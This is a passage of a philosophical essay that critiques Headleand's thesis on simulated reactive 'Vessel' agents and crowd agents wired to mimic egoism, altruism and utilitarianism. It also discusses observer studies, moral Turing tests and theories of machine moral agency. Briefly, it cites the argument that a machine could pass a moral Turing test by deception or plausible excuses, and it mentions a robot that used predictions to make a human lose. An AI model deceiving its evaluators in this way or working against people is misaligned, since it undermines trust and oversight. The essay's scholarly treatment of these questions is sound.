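The Utilitarian Vessel loses this protection because its weights give each Vessel a slightly different aim. If both Vessels used these weights in the first situation, 4 patches apart, each would value giving 2 units to the other at 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, less than 1 unit for itself, so both would take. They would give only if they were within 2.5 patches of each other, where the other's weight is above 0.5. Parfit finds the same problem in common-sense morality, which gives priority to one's own family. In his example, two parents who cannot communicate can each save either their own child from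 some harm or the other's child from a greater one. If each saves their own, both children suffer the greater harm.

The simulated altruists come close to collective self-defeat. An Altruism Vessel with its empathy sensor off is a Hedonism Vessel, so comparing the two populations shows what happens when everyone gives way to neighbours in distress and when nobody does. With one resource, an average of 4.6 of an Altruism Vessel's 14 companions survived, compared with 9.3 of a Hedonism Vessel's, which is a very bad result for agents that aim to keep others alive. But the Altruism Vessels did not successfully follow altruism, since many of their departures probably helped nobody. The figures are therefore better evidence against the rule of leaving a lamp whenever a neighbour is in distress than against altruism itself.

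Whether selfish Vessels would do better by taking turns depends on the stage of the run. With one resource, a Hedonism Vessel had a 67% chance of surviving, compared with 94% for a Value Vessel, so at the start each selfish Vessel would have better prospects if all of them took turns. But once a Vessel has a place in the inner circle, it is fairly safe and has little to gain from sharing. Parfit's definition requires that *each* agent do worse, and the Vessels in the inner circle do not do worse by being selfish.

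Collective self-defeat can count against ethical egoism and ethical altruism, but not against rational egoism. Parfit points out that the self-interest theory applies to everyone but is not a collective code. It is about what each individual has reason to do, and it succeeds at that level. If its followers had to choose a code to teach in schools, they would choose some version of morality instead. Ethical egoism and ethical altruism, however, are moral theories. A moral theory is meant to answer the question "How should we all act?", so Parfit thinks that it must succeed when everyone follows it.

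Some philosophers reject Parfit's requirement. Budolfson (2024) states his view of morality in his title, *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*. Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, argues that self-defeat alone is no reason to reject a theory of what one ought to do, all things considered. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent controls only its own choice and can do no better for itself than to defect. Everyone would do better if all cooperated, but no single agent can bring that about. Fullhart allows that morality might have to meet a special requirement of collective success, but he says we would still need a further argument to show that people should follow morality when it conflicts with self-interest.

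Fullhart's point applies to a Vessel choosing for itself, but a designer who wires all 15 Vessels is choosing a collective code. Headleand concludes that a community does better when its members value their neighbours, but not at their own expense. That is reasonable advice for the designer, but it does not show that an individual Vessel acts wrongly when it keeps its place.

### Making vague theories exact

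A defender of the Vessels could accept most of these mismatches and reply that the purpose of the simulations is to find them. Headleand quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "AI makes Philosophy honest". A programmer who models concern for the greater good has to enter a number for how much a distant stranger counts, which a writer recommending such concern can leave out. Others can then see what follows from that number.

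This is a good defence of simulation, and the Utilitarian Vessel illustrates it well. To build the vessel, Headleand had to decide whether an agent counts itself, whether to take a sum or an average, and how quickly concern should decrease with distance. Utilitarians have to answer similar questions. The altruist design also raises the question of how much someone who helps others without regard to himself should look after himself so that he can go on helping.

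But an exact rule can include details that don't come from the theory. The 5-patch range of the empathy sensor, for example, matches the range of the light sensors and has no basis in utilitarianism. If a population fails because of such a detail, the implementation is at fault. To learn about the theory, one would have to vary the details it leaves open and check whether the result holds. For the Utilitarian Vessel, this would mean at least running it with equal weights, with a sum in place of the average, and with several sensor ranges. All of these versions would meet Headleand's one-line specification, even if they behaved very differently.

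## Whether observers recognise the simulated ethics

Headleand was judging his own designs when he compared each Vessel with its one-line specification. He later ran two studies in which he showed members of the public videos of a simulated crowd escaping from danger and asked which ethical theory the agents seemed to follow. For every type of agent in both studies, more than half of the participants gave the answer he intended. He used these agents, which had more elaborate controls than the Vessels, because he thought the Vessels behaved too simply to stand in for people. The thesis reports no such study of the Vessels.

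### The escaping crowd

The videos show a square hall with obstacles and narrow exits, like a shopping centre. A red circle marks something frightening, such as an explosion, and the agents, shown as plain capsules, try to get out. Some agents are injured at random. An injured agent turns red, slows to a fifth of its normal speed and calls for help. It recovers as soon as another agent touches it. Agents can help others either by rescuing the injured or by making room at an exit.

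Eight drives steer each agent. One draws it towards the exits, another pushes it away from danger, and a third draws it towards agents in need. Most of the others make it flock and avoid obstacles. The agent moves in the average direction of these drives, without looking ahead.

Three modules, derived from the Vessels, strengthen or weaken the agent's drives. The egoism module strengthens its drive to reach an exit and its fear of danger. The altruism module draws it towards the injured and, when its neighbours are doing badly, weakens its concern for its own safety. The utilitarianism module works only when the local group is doing badly overall and the agent is doing well. As with the Vessels, the utilitarian counts itself as part of the group and the altruist does not.

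Every agent had all three modules. In an "altruist", the altruism module had a weight of 0.7 and the other two had 0.15 each. The strength of a drive is roughly

strength = default strength × (1 + the sum of each module's weight × its effect on the drive)

and a negative result counts as zero. The thesis leaves out the 1, but without it, agents with no active modules could not move at all. For an egoist near danger whose neighbours are in distress, the fear drive has a strength of 1.2 × (1 + 0.7 × 2 − 0.15 × 2) = 2.52. The table compares the three types when all their modules are active.

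| Agent | Flee from danger | Go to the injured |
|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 2.52 | 1.03 |
| Altruist | 0 | 1.85 |
| Utilitarian | 1.20 | 2.13 |

The altruist loses its fear entirely, while the utilitarian sets off to help but remains afraid and may turn back. An agent's welfare depends on how close it is to the group and to an exit, so a rescuer's welfare falls as it leaves both behind. Once its welfare is no longer positive, the utilitarianism module switches off, and the pull towards the injured agent falls to 0.73, weaker than the rescuer's fear. While tuning the simulation, Headleand saw utilitarian agents start towards someone and then change direction.

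He also made versions with simulated emotion. Each agent has levels of serotonin, dopamine and adrenaline, which depend on how close it is to the group, an exit and the danger. These levels determine which of eight emotions the agent has, and that emotion gradually changes the weights of its modules. Distress strengthens egoism and weakens the other two modules, while joy does the opposite. A distressed altruist therefore becomes more selfish, and may start helping again once it is safe.

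Before the studies, Headleand collected news footage of crowds in danger and noted that some people ignored others in distress, some started to help and then turned away, and a few moved closer to the danger to help. He then ran 129 simulations, adjusting the settings until each type of agent behaved as he expected. The studies therefore tested whether strangers shared his idea of what each theory looks like in a crowd.

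### Recognising the three theories

In the first study, 51 participants read a one-sentence description of each theory and watched six videos, which showed each type of agent with and without emotion. For each video, they ranked the three theories from most to least likely. The table shows how many ranked the intended theory first.

| Agents shown | Without emotion | With emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 37 (73%) | 39 (76%) |
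| Altruist | 34 (67%) | 29 (57%) |
| Utilitarian | 28 (55%) | 33 (65%) |

If everyone had guessed, about 17 people (33%) would have been right for each video, with a standard deviation of 3.4. Even the lowest number of correct answers, 28, is more than three standard deviations above 17. Emotion made no consistent difference to recognition.

The second study had 78 participants and used the versions with emotion. Headleand added a fourth type of agent with the ethical and emotional modules switched off. These "unmotivated" agents had only their basic drives, so they flocked, avoided obstacles and headed for the exits. The table shows which label participants ranked first.

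| Agents shown | Egoism | Altruism | Utilitarianism | Unmotivated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 48 (62%) | 0 | 4 | 26 |
| Altruist | 2 | 44 (56%) | 28 | 4 |
| Utilitarian | 4 | 24 | 45 (58%) | 5 |
| Unmotivated | 20 | 0 | 10 | 48 (62%) |

Guessing would give about 19.5 correct answers (25%) per video, so these results are also far above chance. They support Headleand's claim that people could identify the behaviour "beyond chance accuracy".

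Chance is a low standard here. A viewer who noticed only whether the agents tended to help one another could guess between altruism and utilitarianism for the helpful agents and between egoism and "unmotivated" for the rest, and would be right half the time. The participants were right in 185 of 312 answers, or 59%.

Observers chose a label from the correct pair 91% of the time, but only 65% of those choices were the right label. They could therefore easily tell whether the agents were helpful, but found it much harder to tell which theory the agents were supposed to follow. The result was least certain for the altruists. Of the 72 people who labelled them as following either altruism or utilitarianism, 44 chose altruism, and random guessing between the two would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 13 attempts.

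Judging by their comments, some people seem to have recognised the utilitarians by their hesitation. In the first study, several mentioned indecision, and one described an agent that went to help another but "changed his mind". The switch in the utilitarianism module causes this hesitation. It can help people choose the right answer in a test with only a few options, but it is not what most people would mean by concern for the general good.

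Headleand supplied the labels, so participants did not have to decide for themselves that the agents were acting ethically. Asking them first to describe each video would have tested whether they saw the behaviour that way without prompting. He also recorded only three videos of each type, so one unusual recording could have affected about a third of the answers for that type.

Both studies used opportunity samples of people who responded to the online survey. Most participants lived in the United Kingdom, and many were under 35. Headleand acknowledges that the samples may not be representative. The results are good evidence that these participants could often match the videos to the labels, but people elsewhere might interpret the same behaviour differently.

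### Egoism or no ethics at all?

Of the 30 people who misidentified the egoists, 26 called them unmotivated. Another 20 people called the unmotivated agents egoists. Headleand attributes this confusion to the two types looking similar and to some participants not accepting egoism as an ethical position.

The descriptions participants read make the second explanation plausible. Egoism meant acting in one's own interest with no obligation to others, and "unmotivated" meant acting without ethical concerns. Someone who thinks selfishness is unethical could apply both descriptions to the same agent. One participant, who wrote that the agent "just looks out for itself, which isn't ethical", had recognised the behaviour Headleand intended but rejected his label for it.

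He thinks the problem is largely one of meaning, because participants rated the egoists the most believable and the unmotivated agents the least. Their ratings are reasonable evidence that the two types looked different, since 74 of the 78 participants rated the egoists higher. But people could have noticed that one crowd looked more lifelike without being able to tell which was supposed to be egoist. Both crowds ran for the exits, and fear outweighed the pull towards the injured in both.

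One could separate the explanations by replacing the labels with descriptions that don't mention ethics, such as "looks after itself" and "moves with the crowd". If participants still confused the two types, the videos would be too similar; otherwise, the word "ethical" would have caused most of the confusion.

Even with perfect videos, viewers could not distinguish an ethical egoist from someone who is merely selfish. An ethical egoist who runs past an injured person believes this is right, while a selfish person may do the same despite thinking it is wrong. Their movements could be identical, so "unmotivated" is not clearly a mistake.

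One participant in the first study called the egoists utilitarian because they left the injured behind "so that everyone else could escape easier". A utilitarian might do the same if stopping to help would block the exit and cause more deaths. Observers often need to know why someone acted, and what they would have done in other circumstances, to tell which theory they are following.

### Which agents people found believable

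After identifying the behaviour, participants rated how believable each video was, from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings.

| Agents shown | Study 1, without emotion | Study 1, with emotion | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Utilitarian | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Altruist | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Unmotivated | – | – | 1.9 |

The egoists scored highest in every column. One participant found the altruists unrealistic because "they didn't protect themselves". The ratings may therefore reflect what participants expected people to do in an emergency as well as the quality of the simulation. An accurate simulation of a very self-sacrificing crowd could score badly because viewers doubt that such crowds exist.

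Participants also ranked the videos from most to least believable. In the second study, 39 of the 78 ranked the egoists first and 54 ranked the unmotivated agents last. Another 13 ranked the egoists last. All but four participants had rated the egoists higher than the unmotivated agents, so at least nine of these 13 must have contradicted their own ratings. Some of them may have misunderstood the ranking question.

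Emotion raised the average rating of every type in the first study. Some participants described the agents without emotion as robotic, and one called them "too purposeful". The thesis reports a significant difference when all three types are combined, but tests each type separately with a rank correlation, which is the wrong test for a difference in ratings. A rank correlation measures whether people who rated one video highly also tended to rate the other highly. It would be perfect whether everyone rated the emotional version exactly one point higher or exactly one point lower.

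A better test counts how many people preferred each version. If emotion made no difference, about as many people should give the emotional version a higher rating as a lower one. The thesis reports enough to work this out:

| Agents shown | Emotional version higher | Equal | Emotional version lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 28 | 14 | 9 |
| Altruist | 19 | 23 | 9 |
| Utilitarian | 31 | 10 | 10 |

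With ties excluded, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the egoists' about once in 400 studies, the utilitarians' about once in 700, and the altruists' about once in 11. Emotion therefore probably made the egoists and utilitarians more believable, but the evidence that it did so for the altruists is weak.

The rating table for the second study also contains an error. For the three ethical types, the column for ratings of 5 repeats the column for ratings of 4, so the egoists' row adds up to 95 participants instead of 78. The printed totals are consistent with the correct number of participants if the egoists received 19 ratings of 5 and the altruists and utilitarians received 4 each. The averages above use these totals, so the error does not change the order of the results.

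### Seeing motives in moving shapes

People readily see motives in shapes much simpler than these agents. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved in and around a rectangle with a door. They asked the first group of 34 students only to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people, and a typical story had two men fighting over a woman. The remaining student described the film in geometric terms but called the large triangle "he" at one point.

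The researchers told a second group, of 36 students, to interpret the shapes as people and then asked about their characters and actions. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the house for protection. The shapes were cardboard cut-outs and had no motives, so widespread agreement among observers can show that a film contains strong cues without showing that anything in it has the motive they see.

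Observers often interpret a movement from what happens before, after or around it. When the disc entered the house during a fight, most students who explained why thought it was hiding. When the large triangle entered the same house just before chasing the disc, they thought it was in pursuit. Similarly, when two animals run in a line, a dog behind a rabbit appears to be chasing it, but a small rabbit behind a large one appears to be following it.

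Timing also affects what observers see. Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* describes a red circle moving towards a green one. We see a collision if the green circle moves when the red one hits it, but if it moves just before contact, it seems to want to escape. Heider and Simmel played their film backwards to a third group, of 44 students. Almost all of them still saw people, but their stories varied much more. A blow from the large triangle became a blow from the small one, because the shape that moves first looks like the cause.

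In the crowd simulation, a path back towards the danger looks like an altruistic rescue only because the agent at the end of it is red and recovers when touched. One could test how much the colour changes matter by removing them and keeping every movement the same. If people then stopped recognising altruism, the colour changes would have been more important than the agents' movement.

It is much harder to guess a mechanism from its behaviour than to build a mechanism that produces the behaviour, according to *Braitenberg Vehicles*, an introduction by a programmer who simulated the vehicles. Braitenberg called this the law of "uphill analysis and downhill invention".

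Analysis is hard partly because different mechanisms can produce the same movement. For example, Braitenberg's "aggression" and "love" vehicles can move identically despite different wiring. Even when they move differently, an observer could think of other wiring that would explain each vehicle's movement.

Utilitarian agents in the crowd simulations had no rule for queueing, but they sometimes seemed to queue at an exit because they arrived in small groups and stacked up behind one another. One egoist turned towards an injured agent, slowed down and then carried on to the exit. It looked like a bystander deciding not to get involved, but Headleand traced the movement to the egoist's altruism module, which had briefly pulled it off course.

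### The Moral Turing Test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* traces the idea of a Moral Turing Test to a paper by Allen, Varner and Zinser in 2000. In this version, the conversation is only about morality, and the machine passes if interrogators cannot identify it more often than chance. The test is attractive because interrogators do not have to agree first on what morality is.

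Headleand rejected this test for his agents because they cannot talk. Wallach and Allen had suggested a version based on conduct, in which a judge reads descriptions of what a person and a machine did, without being told which is which. This version does not require the machine to use language, but it still requires a human for comparison, which Headleand thought impractical for large crowds and dangerous events.

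That problem may be easier to solve than he suggests. *Ascribing Moral Value and the Embodied Turing Test* describes experiments in which people tried to tell when a human was controlling a Sony AIBO robot. A volunteer could similarly steer one of the agents in the simulated hall without being in danger, and observers could compare that agent with the others. However, this would not show whether the volunteer would act the same way in a real emergency.

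Failing such a test would not prove much either. Headleand gives the example of the 2008 BotPrize, in which judges played a shooting game against humans and programs and rated how human each opponent seemed. Only one of the five human players reached the pass mark.

The more serious objection is that imitation is the wrong goal. Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that moral Turing tests are vulnerable to deception, inadequate reasoning and inferior moral performance. For example, a machine might pass by giving plausible excuses for bad decisions, or by copying ordinary human selfishness when it could act better. They think a test based on descriptions of actions has the same basic flaw.

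They recommend verification instead. Designers should make a system's behaviour transparent and have it explicitly represent how it uses norms to make decisions. Someone checking a rescue robot could then examine which norms it applied, as well as whether its actions looked right. Bohn, however, defended the test in *The Moral Turing Test* and published a further defence in 2025.

The crowd agents would not meet Arnold and Scheutz's standard even if every participant had identified them correctly. The strengths of their drives can be inspected, but the agents do not represent norms or use them to make decisions. This matters less for Headleand's purpose of creating believable characters for films and games. An audience that mistakes a drive for compassion is reacting as the filmmaker hoped, but a hospital buying a robot would need to know how it would behave unobserved.

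## What the simulations can show about moral judgement

Three claims about the Vessels are easy to confuse. The sufficiency claim is that simple wiring is enough to produce behaviour that looks ethical. The psychological claim is that human moral judgement works in a similar way. The agency claim is that the Vessels are moral agents. The sufficiency claim could be true even if the other two were false, and each needs different evidence.

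| Claim | Evidence it needs | Position of Headleand's thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | a working example that observers describe in ethical terms | asserts it |
| Psychological | data about people that fit a reactive account better than its rivals | disclaims it, then hints at it |
| Agency | an account of what moral agency requires, and signs that a Vessel has it | disclaims it for "moral agents", asserts it for "ethical agents" |

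### What a working example proves

The sufficiency claim has the best support, because one working example is enough to show that something is possible. However, Headleand is the only observer of the Vessels in the thesis, since the public judged the more elaborate crowd agents instead. The claim is also less demanding than it sounds, because Heider and Simmel's students saw bullying and fear in cardboard shapes that had no wiring. It would be more impressive if a Vessel's behaviour kept looking ethical as the situation changed.

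Headleand says he is not arguing that Vessels work the way living creatures do when they make ethical decisions, though he does not rule it out. In his conclusion, he goes a little further. He suggests that people often react to the current situation instead of planning far ahead, and that his results add, "in a small way", to the evidence for Brooks's belief that the reactive approach could be a model for all natural intelligence.

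The simulations give very little support to the theory that human moral judgement is mostly reactive. A result supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. Headleand chose the wiring to produce the behaviour he wanted, and a skilled designer could probably do that however people make moral judgements. Suppose someone is 20% confident in the theory and thinks the chance of building convincing Vessels is 90% if it is true and 80% if it is false. Success should then raise that person's confidence to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.64), or about 22%. If the two chances are equal, their confidence should not change.

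Evidence about people would be much more informative. A strictly reactive account predicts that people respond the same way whenever the immediate cues are the same. But someone who hears screams from a stage usually stays seated, and would respond differently to the same screams in the street. A defender of the account could count knowing that this is a play as another cue, but the account would then cover agents that remember and interpret their surroundings, which a Vessel does not do.

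### Ethical agents and moral agents

The agency claim depends on definitions. Headleand complains that researchers use "moral agent" and "ethical agent" interchangeably, and he separates them:

- An artificial moral agent can make unsupervised decisions with reference to an understanding of right and wrong, and can be held accountable for them.
- An artificial ethical agent can act "according to a set of morally defined considerations".

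A moral agent has to arrive at its own understanding of moral behaviour, while an ethical agent can get its principles from a designer. Headleand does not claim to have built a moral agent, but he says his agents are certainly ethical agents by his definition.

Whether he is right depends on what "according to" means. A train that happens to arrive on time runs according to the timetable in a weak sense, even if nobody on board has seen the timetable. If the driver checks the timetable and speeds up to arrive on time, the train runs according to it in a stronger sense, because the driver is using it to decide how fast to go. The Vessels act according to moral considerations only in the weak sense. Their behaviour roughly fits a description of a theory, but nothing inside them represents or uses the theory.

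Headleand seems to have the strong sense in mind when he says that a machine guided by principles from its designer would be an ethical agent. The weak sense also covers too much. It would include a thermostat in a care home, which acts according to the consideration that residents should not freeze. Headleand rejects two of Moor's categories because they could describe almost any agent, and his own definition has the same problem if it is loose enough to include the Vessels. His term "ethic-like" suits them better, since it describes actions that appear ethical without necessarily being driven by genuine ethical concerns.

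In 2006, Moor distinguished four kinds of agent: ethical-impact, implicit, explicit and full ethical agents. His later restatement, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, describes implicit agents as having "designed reflexes" and a kind of built-in virtue. It also allows for implicit unethical agents, which have a built-in vice, such as a computer that a virus has configured to send spam. Under this classification, the Altruism Vessel is an implicit ethical agent, and the Egoism Vessel is an implicit unethical one if selfishness is a vice.

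Strictly, the simulated Vessels are only models of implicit ethical agents, because Moor ties ethical impact to harm or benefit to humans, and a simulated Vessel that runs out of charge harms nobody. A real solar vehicle with the same wiring would be an implicit ethical agent if, for example, it carried medicine.

The upper boundary, with explicit agents, is also unclear. Explicit agents adjust general principles to different situations. Headleand's two rules for the Value Vessel look like such principles, but the Vessel does not store them. Winfield's robot with the consequence engine is harder to classify. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* describes the robot's ethics as consequentialist, and the robot compares outcomes for a human before it acts. But it applies one fixed rule to one kind of danger, so it is debatable whether it has a general principle.

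Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, rejects Moor's whole scale and argues that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. On that view, an implicit ethical agent is no more an agent than a toy soldier is a soldier. The labels could still be useful to engineers, who need to distinguish a machine with safety built in from one that works out what is safe. But they would not show that a Vessel has a small degree of the ethical agency that a person has in full.

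### The case against moral agency

The main argument that a Vessel is not a moral agent has three premises:

1. A moral agent is responsible for what it does, so it can deserve praise or blame.
2. To deserve praise or blame, an agent must be able to act on moral reasons, and not merely in accordance with them.
3. A Vessel can act only in accordance with moral reasons.

Premise 1 follows a definition that Headleand quotes from the philosopher Mark Rowlands. By this definition, something is a moral agent if and only if it is morally responsible for its motives and actions, and so can be morally evaluated for them.

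The usual illustration of premise 2 is Immanuel Kant's shopkeeper, who charges inexperienced customers the fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. His action accords with the duty to be honest, but he does not do it out of honesty, and he would presumably cheat if cheating paid better. Moor makes the same distinction when he says that explicit ethical agents act from ethics, "not merely according to ethics". A Vessel is even further from acting on a moral reason, because the shopkeeper at least has a reason of some kind.

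What Headleand calls the mousetrap objection supports premise 3. If an intelligent agent is anything that can close a loop between a sensor and an effector without human intervention, then a mousetrap is one, because the mouse's weight releases the spring. But nobody blames the trap for the mouse's death, because whoever set it is responsible. The Altruism Vessel has more parts, but it also links a sensor to an effector in a way that somebody else chose.

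Patrick Hew, whom Headleand quotes, argues that an agent can deserve moral praise only if outside humans did not supply all of its rules and the mechanisms that produce them. Headleand chose every connection in the Vessels, so they do not meet this requirement. The robots that Waibel and colleagues evolved are a less clear case, because nobody set their connection weights directly, but people supplied the scoring and selection that produced them.

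However, origins cannot be the whole explanation. A Venus flytrap closes when an insect touches its hairs. No human designed it, yet it deserves no blame for the insect's death. Like the mousetrap, it cannot take anything as a reason for or against closing. A Vessel couldn't do so either, even if its wiring had grown by itself, so Hew's condition is at most one requirement among several.

This argument excludes Vessels but not necessarily all machines. Moor doubts that consciousness or free will is needed to make good ethical decisions. A chess program has neither, and it plays well because it gets adequate information and processes it well. He thinks a robot might similarly act on ethical principles without being a full ethical agent.

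The philosopher Kenneth Himma requires more of a moral agent, which he says must be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand moral rules and apply them correctly in ordinary cases. He also thinks that agency requires consciousness. Headleand reports Himma's example of a dog that attacks someone wearing red because a trainer taught it to. The dog's mental state causes the attack, but Himma denies that the dog freely chose it, so the trainer is responsible.

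The Vessels would fail Himma's conditions for moral agency even without the requirement of free choice, because they do not deliberate and have no moral rules to understand. That requirement is open to dispute. Headleand points out that neuroscientists have begun to question free will, and if people lack it, Himma's conditions may leave no moral agents at all.

Rowlands defines a moral subject as anything that is, at least sometimes, motivated to act by moral considerations. A moral subject need not be responsible for its actions. He thinks animals are probably not moral agents but could be moral subjects. For example, a dog that stays with an injured companion might be moved by the companion's distress, even if the dog cannot ask whether it ought to stay.

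This is the most promising category for an Altruism Vessel, since a neighbour's distress does set it in motion. But the Vessel is responding to a colour. If someone swapped the colours so that blue meant pain, it would leave the lamp for contented neighbours and ignore dying ones, because it has no other way to detect that a neighbour is in trouble and no motive that would persist after the swap. Headleand suggests in passing that existing machines already count as moral subjects because they can affect people's rights. That does not follow from Rowlands's definition, because a machine can affect people without being moved by their interests.

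### Morality without a mind

The opposing view denies premise 1. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, separate morality from responsibility and argue for a "mind-less morality". A moral agent, they claim, need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. It needs to meet three criteria:

- Interactivity is the ability to respond to a stimulus by changing state.
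- Autonomy is the ability to change state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability is the ability to change the rules by which the state changes.

Whether something meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, which is roughly the set of features an observer chooses to record. The Value Vessel illustrates this.

| What the observer records | Interactive? | Autonomous? | Adaptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
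| the Vessel's movements and its neighbours' lights | yes | yes, it drives in the dark | apparently |
| the Vessel's charge, welfare and wiring as well | yes | yes, its battery runs down | no |

An observer who records only movements and lights sees the Vessel leave a lamp for a red neighbour once and ignore an identical neighbour another time, so its rule seems to have changed. An observer who also records the value trigger can explain both occasions with one fixed rule. The Vessel is therefore an agent at the first observer's level but not at the second's.

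Floridi and Sanders then define moral goodness with a threshold on what the observer records. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. Suppose the threshold is that no Vessel may stay at a lamp for more than 50 ticks while a neighbour's welfare is below −0.4. An Egoism Vessel in a crowd would probably violate it sooner or later and become evil. The same Vessel would be good if it had the arena to itself. (Both verdicts assume that the observer has chosen a level at which the Vessel counts as an agent in the first place.)

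Defining morality this way lets people identify a program as a source of harm, and stop it, without first settling whether it has a mind. Floridi and Sanders acknowledge as a drawback that the definition would enlarge the class of moral agents to include artificial ones.

Critics think Floridi and Sanders's approach gives up too much. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show differences between human moral agents and computers. It also considers whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. The designer of a hand-wired Vessel clearly remains responsible, because the Vessel never changes its own wiring. Johnson and Miller also respond to Floridi and Sanders in *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008), and Headleand cites them among those who fear that people will blame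 machines to avoid responsibility.

Floridi and Sanders partly answer this fear by separating morality from responsibility, which lets them call a program evil and still hold its designer responsible. The more serious difficulty for anyone interested in moral judgement is that the observer, not the Vessel, supplies the threshold and checks whether the Vessel respects it. Calling the Vessel good means only that its behaviour met someone else's standard, so this version of the agency claim is not much stronger than the sufficiency claim.

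### Fast judgements and reflexes

Another defence of the Vessels is that a reactive agent may not be so different from us if human moral judgements are also quick reactions. Headleand cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argued in 2001 that moral judgements usually come from fast intuitions and that people mostly find reasons for them afterwards. In Haidt's best-known example, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, in secret, using contraception, and neither comes to any harm. Many people immediately say that this was wrong. They then mention dangers that are ruled out in the story, and often keep their verdict when they run out of reasons.

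Critics replied that this leaves out how intuitions form and change. The psychologists David Pizarro and Paul Bloom argued in 2003 that earlier reasoning can shape people's quick reactions, and that people can deliberately change those reactions, for instance by taking someone else's point of view. Other researchers questioned whether people believe that nobody in the story came to harm. If they don't, the danger they mention may be their real reason for the verdict and not an excuse invented later.

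Even if Haidt is right about nearly every case, his theory is about judgements. A person who has an intuition about the brother and sister is evaluating what two other people did, and need not act on it. The same person can disapprove of a Roman emperor or a character in a novel. A judgement can be as fast as a reflex, but it also has content that a reflex lacks, since it holds that some act was wrong. A Vessel's response to red light is only what its own wheels do next. It cannot assess its own past behaviour or that of a neighbour that stayed at a lamp.

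In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Colin Allen gives a better reason to take reactions seriously. He argues that no agent has enough time to compute all the consequences of an action, even with perfect information, so moral agents need dispositions to react in acceptable ways. He also notes that not all basic human decency comes from explicit ethical reasoning. Someone who grabs a child at the edge of a platform has not worked out a theory first, and she would be less likely to save the child if she stopped to do so.

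But for Allen, dispositions are only part of moral agency, because people also evaluate their reactions afterwards. Pride, regret, shame or a reasoned decision to live up to a principle can strengthen or weaken a disposition. A driver who brakes hard for what turns out to be a paper bag acts by reflex, but she can then recognise the mistake, decide that braking was still sensible given what she saw, or practise looking further ahead. Her reflex is that of a moral agent because she can do these things.

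A Vessel reacts without evaluating its reactions. Headleand decided that the Altruism Vessel's tendency to leave whenever a neighbour was suffering was too self-destructive, and added a switch. The Vessels have at most what Wallach and Allen call "operational morality", in which designers largely decide in advance what a machine should do, usually in a closed environment where it has few options. "Functional morality" requires the machine itself to have some capacity for moral reasoning or decision-making.

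Headleand proposes a hybrid of his own as future work, based on two-level utilitarianism, the theory that people should follow intuitive rules in ordinary life and think critically when they face a dilemma. He suggests that the Vessel approach could supply the quick lower layer and something like Winfield's robot the slower upper one. The lower layer seems the right place for reactive wiring, and by adding an upper one Headleand concedes that the wiring is not enough by itself.

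### The neighbour who is not blocked

A simple test shows what the wiring lacks. An Altruism Vessel is parked beside a lamp. Two patches away is a neighbour with a welfare of −0.3, and no other sufferer is in range. The test compares two situations:

- In the blocked case, the neighbour is directly behind the altruist, which stands between it and the brighter light.
- In the unblocked case, the neighbour is off to one side and has a clear path to a free place at the lamp.

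In the blocked case, the altruist can help its neighbour by leaving. In the unblocked case, the neighbour can already reach the lamp and Vessels do not use up the light, so if the altruist leaves, it loses charge without helping the neighbour.

The Altruism Vessel leaves in both cases. Its light sensors have the same readings, nothing has touched its bump sensors, and its empathy value is −0.3 each time, because the empathy sensor does not detect direction. Since the Vessel is reactive, the same readings must produce the same action, and no setting of the resistors or the value trigger can change this. Adding chance would not help much, because a Vessel that left with probability p would act correctly in both cases with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4.

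The blocked and unblocked neighbours must be the same distance away, or a Vessel could pass the test by accident. Suppose a Utilitarian Vessel has a welfare of 0.1. If the blocked neighbour is 2 patches away, the Vessel's empathy value is (0.1 − 0.6 × 0.3)/1.6 = −0.05, and it leaves. If the unblocked neighbour is 4 patches away, the value is (0.1 − 0.2 × 0.3)/1.2, or about 0.03, and it stays. Both actions are correct, but the Vessel is responding to the neighbour's distance, not to whether the neighbour is blocked.

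A designer could fix the Altruism Vessel by adding a sensor at the back and wiring it so that the Vessel responds to red light only when something is directly behind it. The new Vessel would pass the test and would still be reactive. But it would fail a slightly different test, in which the neighbour behind it is in distress but driving away towards another lamp. As with the hole beside the lamp, another sensor would fix that case but not the next one, and the designer, not the Vessel, would have worked out when leaving helps.

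To pass such tests without a new wire for each, an agent would need to compare what would happen to its neighbour if the agent stayed and if it left. Suppose it predicts that a blocked neighbour will have 5% charge after 100 ticks if the agent stays and 30% if it leaves. For an unblocked neighbour, it predicts 30% either way. An agent that leaves only when this helps its neighbour would leave in the first case and stay in the second, and so pass. A consequence engine could make this comparison if its model included lamps, batteries and Vessels that block each other.

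Making the comparison is not enough for moral judgement, since Vanderelst and Winfield's aggressive robot also predicted how its actions would affect a human, and used the predictions to make the human lose. The agent would also have to treat the neighbour's need as a reason to leave, and weigh that reason against others, such as a promise to keep the place for someone else. Moor suggests testing this by asking a robot to justify its decisions and comparing its answers with those of good human decision-makers. A robot could give a persuasive reason that did not cause its action, so researchers would also have to check that it acts differently when that reason no longer applies.

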